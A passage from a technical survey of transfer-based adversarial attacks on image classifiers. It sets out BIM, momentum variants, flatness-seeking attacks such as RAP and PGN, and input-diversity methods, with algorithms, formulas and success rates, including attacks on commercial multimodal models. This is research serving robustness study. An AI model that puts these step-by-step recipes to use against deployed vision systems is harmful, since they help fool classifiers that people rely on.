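Here ξ is standard Gaussian noise and σ sets its size. Averaging over more copies brought the surrogate's gradient closer in direction to the target's, both when the two models were VGGs and when the surrogate was a DenseNet and the target a VGG.

They then split the gradient of a ResNet-34 into a part along this average and a remainder perpendicular to it. A small change in either direction was enough to make the ResNet-34 mislabel an image. On a DenseNet-121, changes along the average still worked to some extent, but changes along the remainder had very little effect. This is good direct evidence for the first premise, since the smooth part of the gradient carries over to another network and the rough part mostly does not.

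Noisy gradients don't by themselves explain why ten steps would transfer worse than one. FGSM's single gradient is as noisy as any of BIM's. If the noise at successive steps were independent, ten steps would tend to average it out, and BIM should transfer better than FGSM. Noise would hurt BIM more only if the attack kept finding and following the surrogate's local roughness as the image changed, which is the second premise of the overfitting argument. Noisy gradients are therefore better seen as part of that argument than as an alternative to it. BIM's perturbations also survived printing and photographing less well than FGSM's, as one would expect if they depended on fine detail.

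Wu and Zhu also point out that similarity between models can't fully explain transfer. BIM images made on DenseNet-121 misled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, but images made on VGG-13 misled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. Similarity is the same in both directions, so something about the surrogate itself must matter too.

### Longer runs

Running only ten or twenty steps seems unlikely to explain BIM's poor transfer in untargeted attacks, because Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found in *On Success and Simplicity* that the success of these attacks on other models levels off quickly. But when they ran targeted attacks for 300 steps at ε = 16, success kept rising. Earlier studies had usually stopped at 20 steps or fewer and concluded that targeted transfer was extremely difficult. The table shows how often DenseNet-121 predicted the chosen class for images made on ResNet-50.

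| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the logit attack with the same code and got 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8%, averaged over five runs. The absolute rates depend heavily on the surrogate. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, the rate for Zhao and colleagues' logit attack also rose, but only from 0.7% to 3.7% after 300 steps.

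The logit loss is simply −z_t, the negative of the chosen class's score. Zhao and colleagues explain its advantage by the size of the gradient. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z_t is p_t − 1, which approaches zero as the surrogate becomes confident in the chosen class, whereas the derivative of the logit loss is always −1. This can't be the full explanation for an attack that uses only signs. With cross-entropy, the input gradient is

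$$-(1 - p_t)\left[\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{k \ne t} \frac{p_k}{1 - p_t}\,\nabla_x z_k\right]$$

The factor 1 − p_t shrinks every entry of the gradient equally, so it changes no signs, at least until the computer rounds it to zero. The momentum term in Zhao and colleagues' attack also rescales every gradient to the same size. The two losses' gradients still differ in direction, because the logit loss only raises the score of the chosen class, while cross-entropy also lowers the scores of the other classes. Cross-entropy puts most weight on the other classes that are still most probable under the surrogate, and another model may rank those classes differently. Zhao and colleagues found that another loss worked less well, and they suggest this may be because it also suppresses other classes.

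These long runs combined BIM with momentum, random resizing and padding of the image, and smoothing of the gradient. Of the three additions, only resizing and padding gave substantial targeted transfer when used alone. The results show that many steps need not harm transfer, but they don't show that this holds for plain BIM.

*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) also found that BIM's transfer fell as the number of steps grew, in this case on models that take both sound and video. Momentum reduced the decline, but transfer still fell when the attack ran long enough. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that MI-FGSM and two other attacks that accumulate gradients do not benefit from more steps, and that too many can harm transfer. The attack it proposes, which brings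 in more varied surrogates as the steps increase, does benefit from more steps.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a targeted attack on six commercial models that process both images and text. Average success rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then was 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. With 100 image pairs per model, this looks more like a plateau than a decline. No single number of steps is best for every attack, and comparing two attacks before both have levelled off can rank them wrongly.

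### The attack or the surrogate

Most of these experiments vary the attack and use a surrogate trained to the highest possible accuracy. Changing the surrogate can matter just as much. Dong and colleagues ran the same ten steps of BIM on three networks at once and tested the images on a fourth. BIM now beat FGSM on every target, with success rates of 43.5% to 72.1%, compared with 35.9% to 45.7% for FGSM.

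Attacks made on a single surrogate can also transfer better if its training stops early. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved versions of a ResNet-18 throughout its training on CIFAR-10 and attacked each one with the same settings (20 steps of 0.005 with ε = 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1). The table gives the accuracy of five separately trained targets under the attack, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

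| Target | BIM, fully trained surrogate | BIM, undertrained surrogate | MI-FGSM, fully trained surrogate | MI-FGSM, undertrained surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 22.4% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| SENet-18 | 24.4% | 2.8% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.4% | 2.8% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 35.4% | 5.6% | 26.6% | 5.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 21.6% | 2.1% | 15.9% | 2.2% |

Momentum lowers the targets' accuracy by a further 4 to 9 points when the surrogate is fully trained. With an undertrained surrogate, it makes almost no difference, but accuracy is already so low that it can't fall much further. In a separate test with one ResNet-18 as the surrogate and another as the target, the best surrogates came from roughly epochs 20 to 40 of about 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). They worked well against the target at almost any stage of its training.

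The effect was smaller on ImageNet, where Miller and Vosoughi tested MI-FGSM, and a MobileNetV2 surrogate gained almost nothing from undertraining. They reported results for the intermediate epoch that transferred best, which slightly overstates how well the method would work for an attacker who had to choose the epoch in advance.

In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) dealt with that problem by using separate images and target models to choose the stopping point. They confirmed that BIM transfers best from surrogates about one or two thirds of the way through training. The exceptions were two vision transformer targets on ImageNet, for which success was flat towards the end of training.

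Gubri and colleagues found evidence against a common explanation, which is that networks first learn robust features, meaning patterns that stay useful under small adversarial changes, and only later learn fragile ones that transfer less well. They trained surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one designed to contain mostly robust features and the other mostly fragile ones. Attacks from both sets of surrogates transferred best around the middle of training and then got worse. If the explanation were right, transfer from the fragile features should have improved with longer training.

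Researchers found a closer link between transfer and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Transfer peaked just after the learning rate dropped, and moving the drop to a different epoch usually moved the peak too. Sharpness, which is how much small changes to a network's weights can raise its loss, fell at the same time.

To test whether sharpness matters, they trained surrogates with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each training step, SAM moves the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. The table gives average success rates on ten targets at ε = 4.

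| Training of the ResNet-50 surrogate | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, in full | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| Standard, stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| Adversarial, with tiny perturbations | 49.7% | 62.5% |
| SAM, with an unusually long uphill move | 48.8% | 85.5% |

Early stopping helps much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but SAM helps a lot on both. SAM surrogates trained with the long uphill move were often less accurate on clean ImageNet photographs than those trained with the usual one, so better classification doesn't explain the gain. The link to the overfitting argument is indirect, though, because SAM makes the loss smoother with respect to the weights, and that doesn't guarantee a smoother loss with respect to the image, which is what BIM changes. However, Miller and Vosoughi attributed the better transfer of their undertrained surrogates to lower curvature and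 fewer local maxima.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that, with the same attack at ε = 16, images made on adversarially trained surrogates lowered other models' accuracy more than images made on standard surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared only defended models. It ranked 68 of them by their resistance to white-box attacks and drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking. Across nine attacks, the correlations between a surrogate's robustness and transfer were between −0.5 and 0.5. The paper concludes that the surrogate's robustness isn't a significant factor, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The two findings could both hold if some adversarial training improves transfer but additional robustness doesn't.

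Both the attack and the surrogate contribute to poor transfer. On ImageNet at ε = 4, Gubri and colleagues raised the average success rate from 17.8% to 48.8% by training the surrogate with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and leaving the attack unchanged. On the standard surrogate, adding momentum to the attack raised the rate to 26.8%, and adding random resizing instead raised it to 47.0%. Combining random resizing with the SAM surrogate raised it to 72.5%.

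The first premise therefore holds, provided that "fine detail" includes detail that related networks share. The second premise, that repeated steps exploit fine detail, holds only when the surrogate's loss is rough and the attack does little to smooth or vary its gradients. The conclusion holds only under the same conditions, and even then, unused budget may explain part of the decline that Dong and colleagues measured.

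## Adding momentum to the iterations

BIM uses each gradient for only one step. Dong and colleagues instead kept a running sum of the gradients and stepped along the sign of the sum. Their attack, MI-FGSM, uses momentum, an old technique for speeding up gradient descent. They wanted to keep BIM's near-perfect success on the surrogate while avoiding the overfitting that seemed to make it transfer poorly.

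The attacker chooses a budget ε, a number of steps T and a decay factor μ, and sets α = ε/T. The attack starts from the clean image with a running sum g of zero, and each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
2. Divide it by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is its L₁ norm.
3. Multiply g by μ and add the divided gradient to it.
4. Move every pixel value by α, up if its entry in g is positive and down if it is negative.

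In symbols,

$$g^{(n+1)} = \mu\, g^{(n)} + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(n)}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(n)}, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x^{(n+1)} = x^{(n)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(g^{(n+1)}\right)$$

MI-FGSM becomes targeted in the same way as BIM.

The division in line 2 scales every step's gradient to the same total size before it is added to the sum. Dong and colleagues note that other norms would work too. Without the division, larger gradients would count for more in the sum. The cross-entropy gradient contains the factor 1 − p_y, where p_y is the surrogate's probability for the correct class. If p_y is 0.999 on the clean image and 0.1 a few steps later, this factor rises from 0.001 to 0.9. With everything else equal, the later gradient would be 900 times as large as the first, and the first would have almost no effect on the sum. BIM doesn't need the division because it uses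 only the gradient's signs, which stay the same when the gradient is multiplied by a positive number.

The division uses one number for the whole image, so it preserves the relative sizes of the entries for different pixel values. A large entry for one pixel value at one step can therefore outweigh several small entries of the opposite sign for that pixel value at later steps.

A gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ in the sum. With μ = 0, only the current gradient counts, and the attack is BIM. With μ = 1, all gradients so far have equal weight. Above 1, older gradients have more weight, and if μ is large enough, the first outweighs all the others together. Every step then goes in the same direction, and the attack ends at the FGSM image. MI-FGSM therefore lies between BIM and FGSM.

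### One pixel value over four steps

Suppose the gradient entries for one pixel value are +3, −1, +3 and −1 over four steps, already on a common scale. With μ = 1, the two attacks do the following:

| Step | Gradient | BIM | Running sum | MI-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3 | up | 3 | up |
| 2 | −1 | down | 2 | up |
| 3 | +3 | up | 5 | up |
| 4 | −1 | down | 4 | up |

BIM returns the pixel to its starting value, while MI-FGSM raises it at every step, by 6.4 in total if α = 1.6. The positive gradient entries are three times as large as the negative ones, but BIM doesn't use this difference because it takes the sign of each gradient separately. MI-FGSM raises the value at every step for any μ above 1/3. At μ = 0.3, the sum after the second step is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the pixel value goes up and down as in BIM.

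Real gradients change as the image changes, so the two attacks use different gradients once their paths diverge. Take the two-pixel loss used earlier to illustrate BIM, 1.5a + 2.5b − ab with ε = 4 and α = 1. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 makes the same first two moves as BIM. At step 3 the gradient entry for the first pixel value turns negative, but the running sum is still slightly positive (0.375 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.125), so the attack raises that value once more and only starts lowering it at step 4. After five steps it has gained 7.5 in loss, compared with 12.5 for BIM. It reaches the best point within the budget in ten steps, compared with eight for BIM. Momentum can thus slow an attack down on the surrogate, even if it helps on other models.

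### Results with one surrogate

Dong and colleagues tested the attacks on the 1,000 ImageNet images described earlier, with ε = 16, ten steps and μ = 1. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, both iterative attacks misled it on 100% of the images. The table gives their success on other models. The averages cover four ordinary surrogates. The adversarially trained targets are three models whose training included adversarial examples made on other networks.

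| Surrogate and target | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 to Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Average of 12 pairs of ordinary networks | 28.6% | 24.2% | 52.4% |
| Average of 12 pairs with an adversarially trained target | 10.6% | 7.0% | 17.0% |

Momentum more than doubled BIM's success rate in ten of the twelve ordinary pairs and nearly doubled it in the other two, where the target was Inception v3.

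Two later papers repeated Dong's comparison on their own samples of 1,000 images and also found that momentum helped BIM transfer. In Dong's experiment, momentum raised BIM's success rate from 19.9% to 48.0% when attacks made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception-ResNet v2. For the same pair of models, the rate rose from 18.5% to 42.0% in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) and from 21.9% to 47.9% in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (Wang, Yan and Wei, 2022).

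Momentum also more than doubled BIM's average success rate against the adversarially trained models, but that average had been so low that most adversarial images still failed to fool them. The highest success rate among the twelve pairs of surrogate and target was 26.1%. Dong and colleagues called the single-surrogate attack ineffective against these models and used several surrogates at once to raise the success rate.

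Targeted attacks gain little from momentum alone. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) ran targeted attacks for 400 steps with the logit loss and a ResNet-50 surrogate. Adding momentum to BIM raised the success rate on DenseNet-121 from 4.5% to 6.3% but lowered it on VGG-16 from 2.4% to 2.2%.

### Decay factor, steps and budget

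With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. On each of three other networks, the success rate rose to a single peak near μ = 1 and then fell. MI-FGSM is equivalent to BIM when μ = 0 and turns into FGSM when μ is very large, but with μ in between it did far better than either. Combining the gradients therefore works better than using only the first or only the latest.

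As the number of steps increased from one to ten, MI-FGSM's success on other networks stayed high while BIM's fell. Momentum seems to keep additional steps from reducing transfer, at least over this range.

To test the effect of the perturbation budget ε, they fixed α at 1 and varied ε from 1 to 40, so the number of steps grew with ε. Success on ResNet-152 rose roughly linearly for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM. An attacker using MI-FGSM can therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller, less visible change. FGSM became less successful on its own surrogate when ε was large, as one would expect if its linear approximation no longer held at that distance.

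### Steadier directions

Dong and colleagues' main explanation is that momentum stabilises the direction of the steps. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two steps point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On Inception v3, the average similarity between successive steps over 1,000 images was higher for MI-FGSM than for BIM.

That result was almost guaranteed, because the running sums at two successive steps share all their gradients except the newest one. If the gradients were pure noise, all of the same length and unrelated to each other, the sums after nine and ten steps with μ = 1 would still have a cosine similarity of √0.9, or about 0.95. The cosine similarity of their signs would be about 0.8, while that of successive BIM steps would be close to 0. So the measurement confirms that the algorithm steadies the steps, but it can't show that steadiness improves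 transfer.

Better evidence that steadier gradients improve transfer comes from an attack that steadies them without using earlier steps. At each step, Wang, Yan and Wei averaged the gradient over several copies of the current image, each randomly padded and then resized to the original dimensions. This also raised the cosine similarity between successive gradients. When examples made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception-ResNet v2, the method raised BIM's success rate from 21.9% to 53.8%, slightly more than momentum did, and the two methods together reached 76.1%. However, random padding also changes the surrogate's input, which might help transfer for reasons unrelated to steadiness.

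Averaging could help even if no single gradient is very good. Suppose that at each of ten steps, the gradient has a 60% chance of pointing a pixel value in the direction that would mislead the target, independently of the other steps, and that all the gradients are equally strong. BIM follows each gradient separately, so on average it moves the pixel 0.2ε in the useful direction. Momentum with μ = 1 follows the majority of the gradients so far, with ties broken by a coin toss. The majority is right 60% of the time at the first step and 73% of the time by the tenth, so the average useful movement is about 0.35ε.

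The sign of BIM's total movement is the majority sign of all ten gradients, and so is the direction of momentum's last step. In this example, BIM therefore moves in mostly the right direction, but not far enough.

### Escape from poor local maxima

Dong and colleagues also argue that momentum carries the image past the poor local maxima that they blame for BIM's overfitting. BIM stops climbing when the gradient reverses, whereas a running sum keeps the image moving in the same direction for a while, as it did in the two-pixel example.

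If a "poor" maximum is one with a low loss on the surrogate, momentum should lead to a higher surrogate loss than BIM. Success rates on the surrogate can't show whether it does, because both attacks already succeed at least 98% of the time. Mądry and colleagues also ran many random restarts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that they ended at very similar loss values, so attacks rarely seem to get stuck at an unusually low maximum, at least on those networks.

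If "poor" means a maximum that doesn't transfer, the explanation is more plausible, but it nearly restates the overfitting argument. To test it, researchers would have to follow individual images and check whether BIM settles in regions that mislead only the surrogate while MI-FGSM passes through them. The steadier directions that Dong and colleagues measured are consistent with MI-FGSM escaping these regions, but they would occur even if it didn't.

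### A larger total perturbation

Momentum reduces the number of reversals, so it wastes less of the budget than BIM, and the larger perturbation may itself improve transfer. *Looking From the Future* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that the average of several sign steps has a smaller Euclidean length than a single step unless all the steps are identical, which would require a strictly linear function. If the signs at ten steps of 1.6 were independent coin tosses, a pixel value would typically end about 1.6 × √10 ≈ 5 from its original value, less than a third of the budget.

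Momentum must find a better direction than the first gradient gives, because the size of the perturbation can't fully explain its higher success rates. FGSM moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, which is the most any attack within the same budget can do, yet its average success rate on ordinary networks is 28.6%, compared with 52.4% for MI-FGSM. Dong and colleagues found a similar advantage when they limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to that of a change of 16 at every pixel value. The one-step attack uses the whole permitted length at once, and ten steps of a tenth of that length can't add up to more. Averaged over the same twelve pairs, the success rates were 42.5% for one step, 42.3% for ten steps and 68.5% for ten steps with momentum.

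The comparison with BIM is less clear, because BIM's perturbation is usually smaller. Qin and colleagues' untargeted experiments took 400 steps of size 2 at ε = 16, so BIM had plenty of steps to spare for reversals. Over twelve surrogate-target pairs made from four surrogates, momentum raised the average success rate from 57.6% to 65.9%, a gain of about 8 points, compared with 28 points in Dong's experiment. With Inception v3 alone as the surrogate, momentum raised Qin's average from 51.8% to 60.6%, so a lack of room for improvement over BIM doesn't fully explain the smaller gain. Miller and Vosoughi also gave BIM twice the steps it needed to reach the edge of the budget, and momentum added only 4 to 9 points with a fully trained surrogate.

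A good part of the 28 points may therefore come from using more of the budget. We can't tell how much, because the experiments also differ in their targets and number of steps.

A direct test would generate BIM and MI-FGSM perturbations for the same images on the same surrogate, scale the longer of each pair down to the Euclidean length of the shorter, and try both on other models. Whether MI-FGSM kept its lead would show whether the lead came from the direction of its perturbations or their size. A second version could replace every change with +ε or −ε of the same sign, so that both perturbations used the full budget. It would need a rule for pixel values with no net change, and it would discard the information in BIM's perturbations about how consistently the gradients pushed each value. Both versions should also measure success on the surrogate, since rescaling might make a perturbation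 less effective even there.

### The comparison with training

Dong and colleagues base their last explanation on their analogy between making an adversarial example and training a model. They argue that momentum usually improves generalisation in training, so it is reasonable to expect it to improve transfer.

The analogy has been useful for generating ideas, but it is a fairly weak explanation. It led to the prediction that other tricks from training would help too, and several later attacks started from that suggestion. However, a network learns from many images, while the attack in these experiments has only one surrogate to learn from and takes ten steps. Saying that momentum helps transfer because it helps generalisation also doesn't explain why it helps generalisation.

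### Looking ahead and sampling nearby

Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a variant of momentum from the optimisation literature, computes the gradient at the point to which the running sum is about to carry the search. The attack based on it, NI-FGSM, replaces the current image in the gradient calculation with

$$\tilde{x}^{(n)} = x^{(n)} + \alpha\,\mu\, g^{(n)}$$

and otherwise follows MI-FGSM. It still needs only one gradient per step. If the surrogate's loss is about to turn down, the gradient at the point ahead reveals this one step earlier.

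The size of NI-FGSM's look-ahead depends on how the gradient is normalised. For a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, the entries of a gradient divided by its L₁ norm have an average absolute value of 1/268,203. If the formula is taken literally, the look-ahead would be less than a ten-thousandth of one unit on the 0 to 255 scale, which could hardly change the gradient. The gains reported for NI-FGSM make more sense if the code divides by the average absolute entry instead of the sum, which would make the look-ahead comparable to a normal step. MI-FGSM would take the same steps with either normalisation, because the change only multiplies g by a constant.

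Wang, Lin and colleagues asked whether the running sum is the best direction in which to look ahead. Their PI-FGSM uses only the previous step's gradient for this purpose. Their enhanced-momentum attack, EMI-FGSM, goes further and averages the gradients at 11 points spread along the same line, on both sides of the current image, before adding them to the running sum. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

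| Attack | Inception v4 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 44.5% | 6.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 51.9% | 5.7% |
| PI-FGSM | 60.2% | 6.5% |
| EMI-FGSM | 72.7% | 10.9% |

Looking ahead by itself helped only on the ordinary network. EMI-FGSM improved both results, but it computes eleven gradients at each step, while the others compute one.

The variance-tuned attack, VMI-FGSM, samples random points around the image instead. It adds a correction v to the current gradient before dividing by the norm, with

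$$v^{(n+1)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J\left(\theta, x^{(n)} + r_i, y\right) - \nabla_x J\left(\theta, x^{(n)}, y\right)$$

where r₁ to r_m are random changes within a set range. In spite of the name, v is a difference between gradients and not a variance. It records how far the gradient at the last image was from the average gradient around it. If that difference is much the same at the current image, adding v replaces the current gradient with the average over its neighbourhood.

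### Flat maxima

All these methods use gradients from more than one point, and the flat-maximum account could explain why that should help in each case. A maximum of the surrogate's loss is flat if the loss stays high all around it, and sharp if the loss drops quickly. The target's loss differs in detail from the surrogate's, so its corresponding maximum may be in a slightly different place. An image at a sharp maximum of the surrogate's loss may therefore have a low loss on the target, while an image at a flat maximum will probably still have a high one.

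Two made-up peaks illustrate the trade-off between height and flatness. One has a loss of 10 at the top and drops by 4d² at distance d, and the other has a loss of 9 at the top and drops by only 0.5d². If the target's peaks lie half a unit away, an image on the sharp peak still has a slightly higher loss on the target, 9 against about 8.9. At one unit, the image on the flat peak has the higher loss, 8.5 against 6. At four units, the loss on the flat peak is down to 1, so flatness no longer helps much.

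The averaging methods fit this account. The average of the gradients at many nearby points is the gradient of the average loss over those points, so an attack that follows it climbs a smoothed version of the surrogate's loss. Smoothing reduces narrow spikes in the loss much more than broad plateaus. Momentum has a similar but cruder effect, because it combines gradients from the points that the image has already passed through.

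Qin and colleagues built an attack directly on this idea. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) maximises the lowest loss in a neighbourhood of the adversarial example:

$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{|n_i| \le \varepsilon_n} \; J(\theta, x' + n, y)$$

At each step, RAP first uses several inner gradient-sign steps to search for the small change n that most reduces the surrogate's loss. It then computes the gradient at x' + n and applies the resulting step to x'. The limit ε_n on the size of n was 12 with plain BIM and 16 with momentum. Starting the inner search only after 100 ordinary steps usually worked slightly better, perhaps because there is little point in protecting an attack against n before it works on the surrogate.

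Over the twelve pairs, RAP without the late start raised BIM's average success rate from 57.6% to 66.9% and MI-FGSM's from 65.9% to 82.2%. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the loss plotted along random directions was flatter with RAP than without it. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, however, RAP left BIM's success rate almost unchanged (41.6% and 42.8%) while raising MI-FGSM's from 51.0% to 64.0%. This suggests that seeking flat regions is not enough on its own to improve transfer, although the search may have failed to find a flat region for BIM in that case.

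Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, penalised steepness instead. Their attack, PGN, subtracts λ times the Euclidean length of the gradient from the loss. The gradient of this penalised loss involves second derivatives, which are expensive to compute, so they approximated it by comparing two ordinary gradients. Let u be the direction of the gradient, scaled to length one. The approximation is

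$$(1 - \delta)\,\nabla_x J(x) + \delta\,\nabla_x J(x - \alpha u), \qquad \delta = \lambda / \alpha$$

The attack uses a weighted average of the gradient at the current point and the gradient a small step downhill. At each iteration, it computes this average at 20 random points around the image, averages the results and adds momentum.

They compared PGN with the earlier attacks on Inception v3. The number of gradients per image in the table follows from their settings. The last column is for an adversarially trained model.

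| Attack | Gradients per image | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 51.0% | 10.9% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 61.4% | 11.5% |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 80.7% | 17.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 74.8% | 25.0% |
| PGN | 400 | 90.6% | 45.3% |
| RAP | about 3,400 | 84.5% | 31.9% |

The attacks that sample many points all beat the two that don't, but computation alone doesn't determine the ranking, since RAP uses far more gradients than PGN and does worse. RAP and PGN sample downhill, EMI-FGSM samples both ways along a line, and VMI-FGSM samples in random directions. Using several nearby gradients seems to matter more than exactly where they come from, although Wang, Lin and colleagues found that sampling along the previous gradient worked better than sampling at random.

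### Does flatness cause the transfer?

The most controlled comparison in Ge and colleagues' paper is between plain BIM and BIM with the penalty. With exact second derivatives, success on Inception v4 rose from 27.8% to 39.2%, but the attack took about nine times as long. The two-gradient approximation reached 37.9% in less than twice the time of plain BIM. Neither momentum nor averaging over 20 points was involved. However, the penalised version also computes its gradients at a random point near the image instead of at the image itself, and part of the gain could come from that randomness.

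In the full attack, success on ordinary and adversarially trained targets increased with δ and peaked at 0.5. Setting δ = 0 amounts to averaging over random points without the penalty, so the downhill gradients do help. But they also double the number of points in the average, which might help as much as flattening the maximum does.

The size of the neighbourhood is also surprising. Ge and colleagues state their hypothesis for a small region around the adversarial example, yet ordinary targets were easiest to mislead when the random points lay up to 3ε away, which is three times the perturbation budget, or 48 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Success on adversarially trained targets kept rising beyond that distance. The result fits the idea that models have losses with a similar broad shape, but the attack seems to benefit more from smoothing on a large scale than from flatness right around the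 image.

There are few direct observations of flatness. Ge and colleagues plotted the loss around adversarial examples for two randomly chosen images, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) plotted it for four images. In both papers, the new attack had the flattest peaks and transferred best. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) cites the success of RAP and PGN as evidence that flatness and transfer are positively correlated. But an attack designed to find flat maxima can transfer well for some other reason, such as less noisy gradients or a larger perturbation.

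*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) measured flatness by how much the loss varies around adversarial examples. It warns that this figure isn't comparable between attacks, because an attack that reaches a higher loss also tends to show larger variations. A low figure can also mean that an attack has achieved little. A clean image that the surrogate classifies with near certainty usually has a tiny gradient and so lies in a very flat region, but it isn't adversarial. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) argues that an attack must find a region where the loss is both high and flat, and calls this a significant challenge.

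There is also a gap in the argument for RAP. Qin and colleagues motivate it by imagining a small change to the surrogate's weights, but RAP tests changes to the image. Both kinds of change can move an image relative to a decision boundary, but a loss that is flat with respect to pixel values isn't necessarily flat with respect to weights. Two separately trained networks, especially of different designs, also differ by much more than a small change to their weights.

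Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory linking flatness to transfer. In *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) called the common belief in such a link questionable for that reason, and they derived a bound on transfer that they say challenges it. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* is more favourable to the link. Its bound on how badly an attack can do on the target has one term for sharpness on the surrogate and another for the difference between surrogate and target, so a flat solution helps if that difference is limited. In the example of the two peaks, the difference is the distance d, which an attacker with no access to the target can't measure.

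## Transforming the input at each step

Training a network on resized, cropped or rotated copies of its images as well as the originals, known as augmentation, is a standard way to reduce overfitting. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, applied the same idea to attacks. They also drew on earlier work showing that simple image transformations often make adversarial examples harmless. Their method, DI-FGSM, is BIM with gradients computed on randomly resized and padded copies of the current image.

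For an image of 299 × 299 pixels, each step goes as follows:

1. With probability p, transform the current image as in lines 2 and 3. Otherwise leave it as it is and go to line 4.
2. Pick a random whole number s from 299 to 329 and resize the image to s × s.
3. Pad the result with zeros to 330 × 330, with the image at a random position inside the frame.
4. Compute the loss on this input, and the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixel values.
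5. Carry the gradient back through the padding and resizing to the original 299 × 299 pixels.
6. Move each original pixel value by α along the sign of its gradient entry, and clip as in BIM.

With R for the random transformation of lines 1 to 3, drawn afresh at each step,

$$x^{(n+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x^{(n)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, R(x^{(n)}), y)\right)\right\}$$

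The attacker uses the transformed copies only to compute gradients. The finished adversarial example is a 299 × 299 image within ε of the original, and the attacker submits it without resizing or padding.

If line 2 draws a size of 310, the image grows by 3.7%, leaving 330 − 310 = 20 pixels of padding along each axis. Between 0 and 20 of these can go on the left, and likewise at the top, so there are 21² = 441 possible positions. A draw of 299 allows 1,024 positions, and a draw of 329 allows only four. Over all sizes there are 11,439 different transformed inputs, and a run of about 19 steps with p = 0.5 uses nine or ten of them. The transformations are all mild, since the image never grows by more than about 10%.

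Line 5 is an application of the chain rule. Resizing by interpolation makes each new pixel value a weighted average of old ones, and padding adds constants, so the transformation has the form R(x) = Ax for some matrix A. The gradient with respect to the original pixels is then

$$\nabla_x J(R(x)) = A^{\top}\, \nabla_u J(u) \quad \text{at } u = Ax$$

For example, suppose a row of two values, a and b, is enlarged to three: a, (a + b)/2 and b. If the gradient entries for the three new values are 2, −3 and 1, then the gradient for the original a is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the gradient for the original b is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The attack therefore raises a and lowers b, even though the entry for b in the enlarged row is positive. Gradient entries for the padding have no effect.

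When p = 0, DI-FGSM is the same as BIM. The combined attack, M-DI-FGSM, uses the gradient from line 5 to update MI-FGSM's running sum. Both versions compute one gradient per step, so they need little more computation than BIM.

### One random copy or an average over many

DI-FGSM uses transformations similar to those in training augmentation, but to change the image rather than the network's weights. It is closer to expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues presented in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Kurakin and colleagues had photographed their printed images from roughly straight ahead, but Athalye and colleagues wanted examples that would mislead a known network from many angles and distances.

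EOT maximises the average log-probability of a chosen class t over a whole distribution of transformations, minus a penalty for visible change:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\log p_t(R(x')) - \lambda\, d\left(R(x'), R(x)\right)\right]$$

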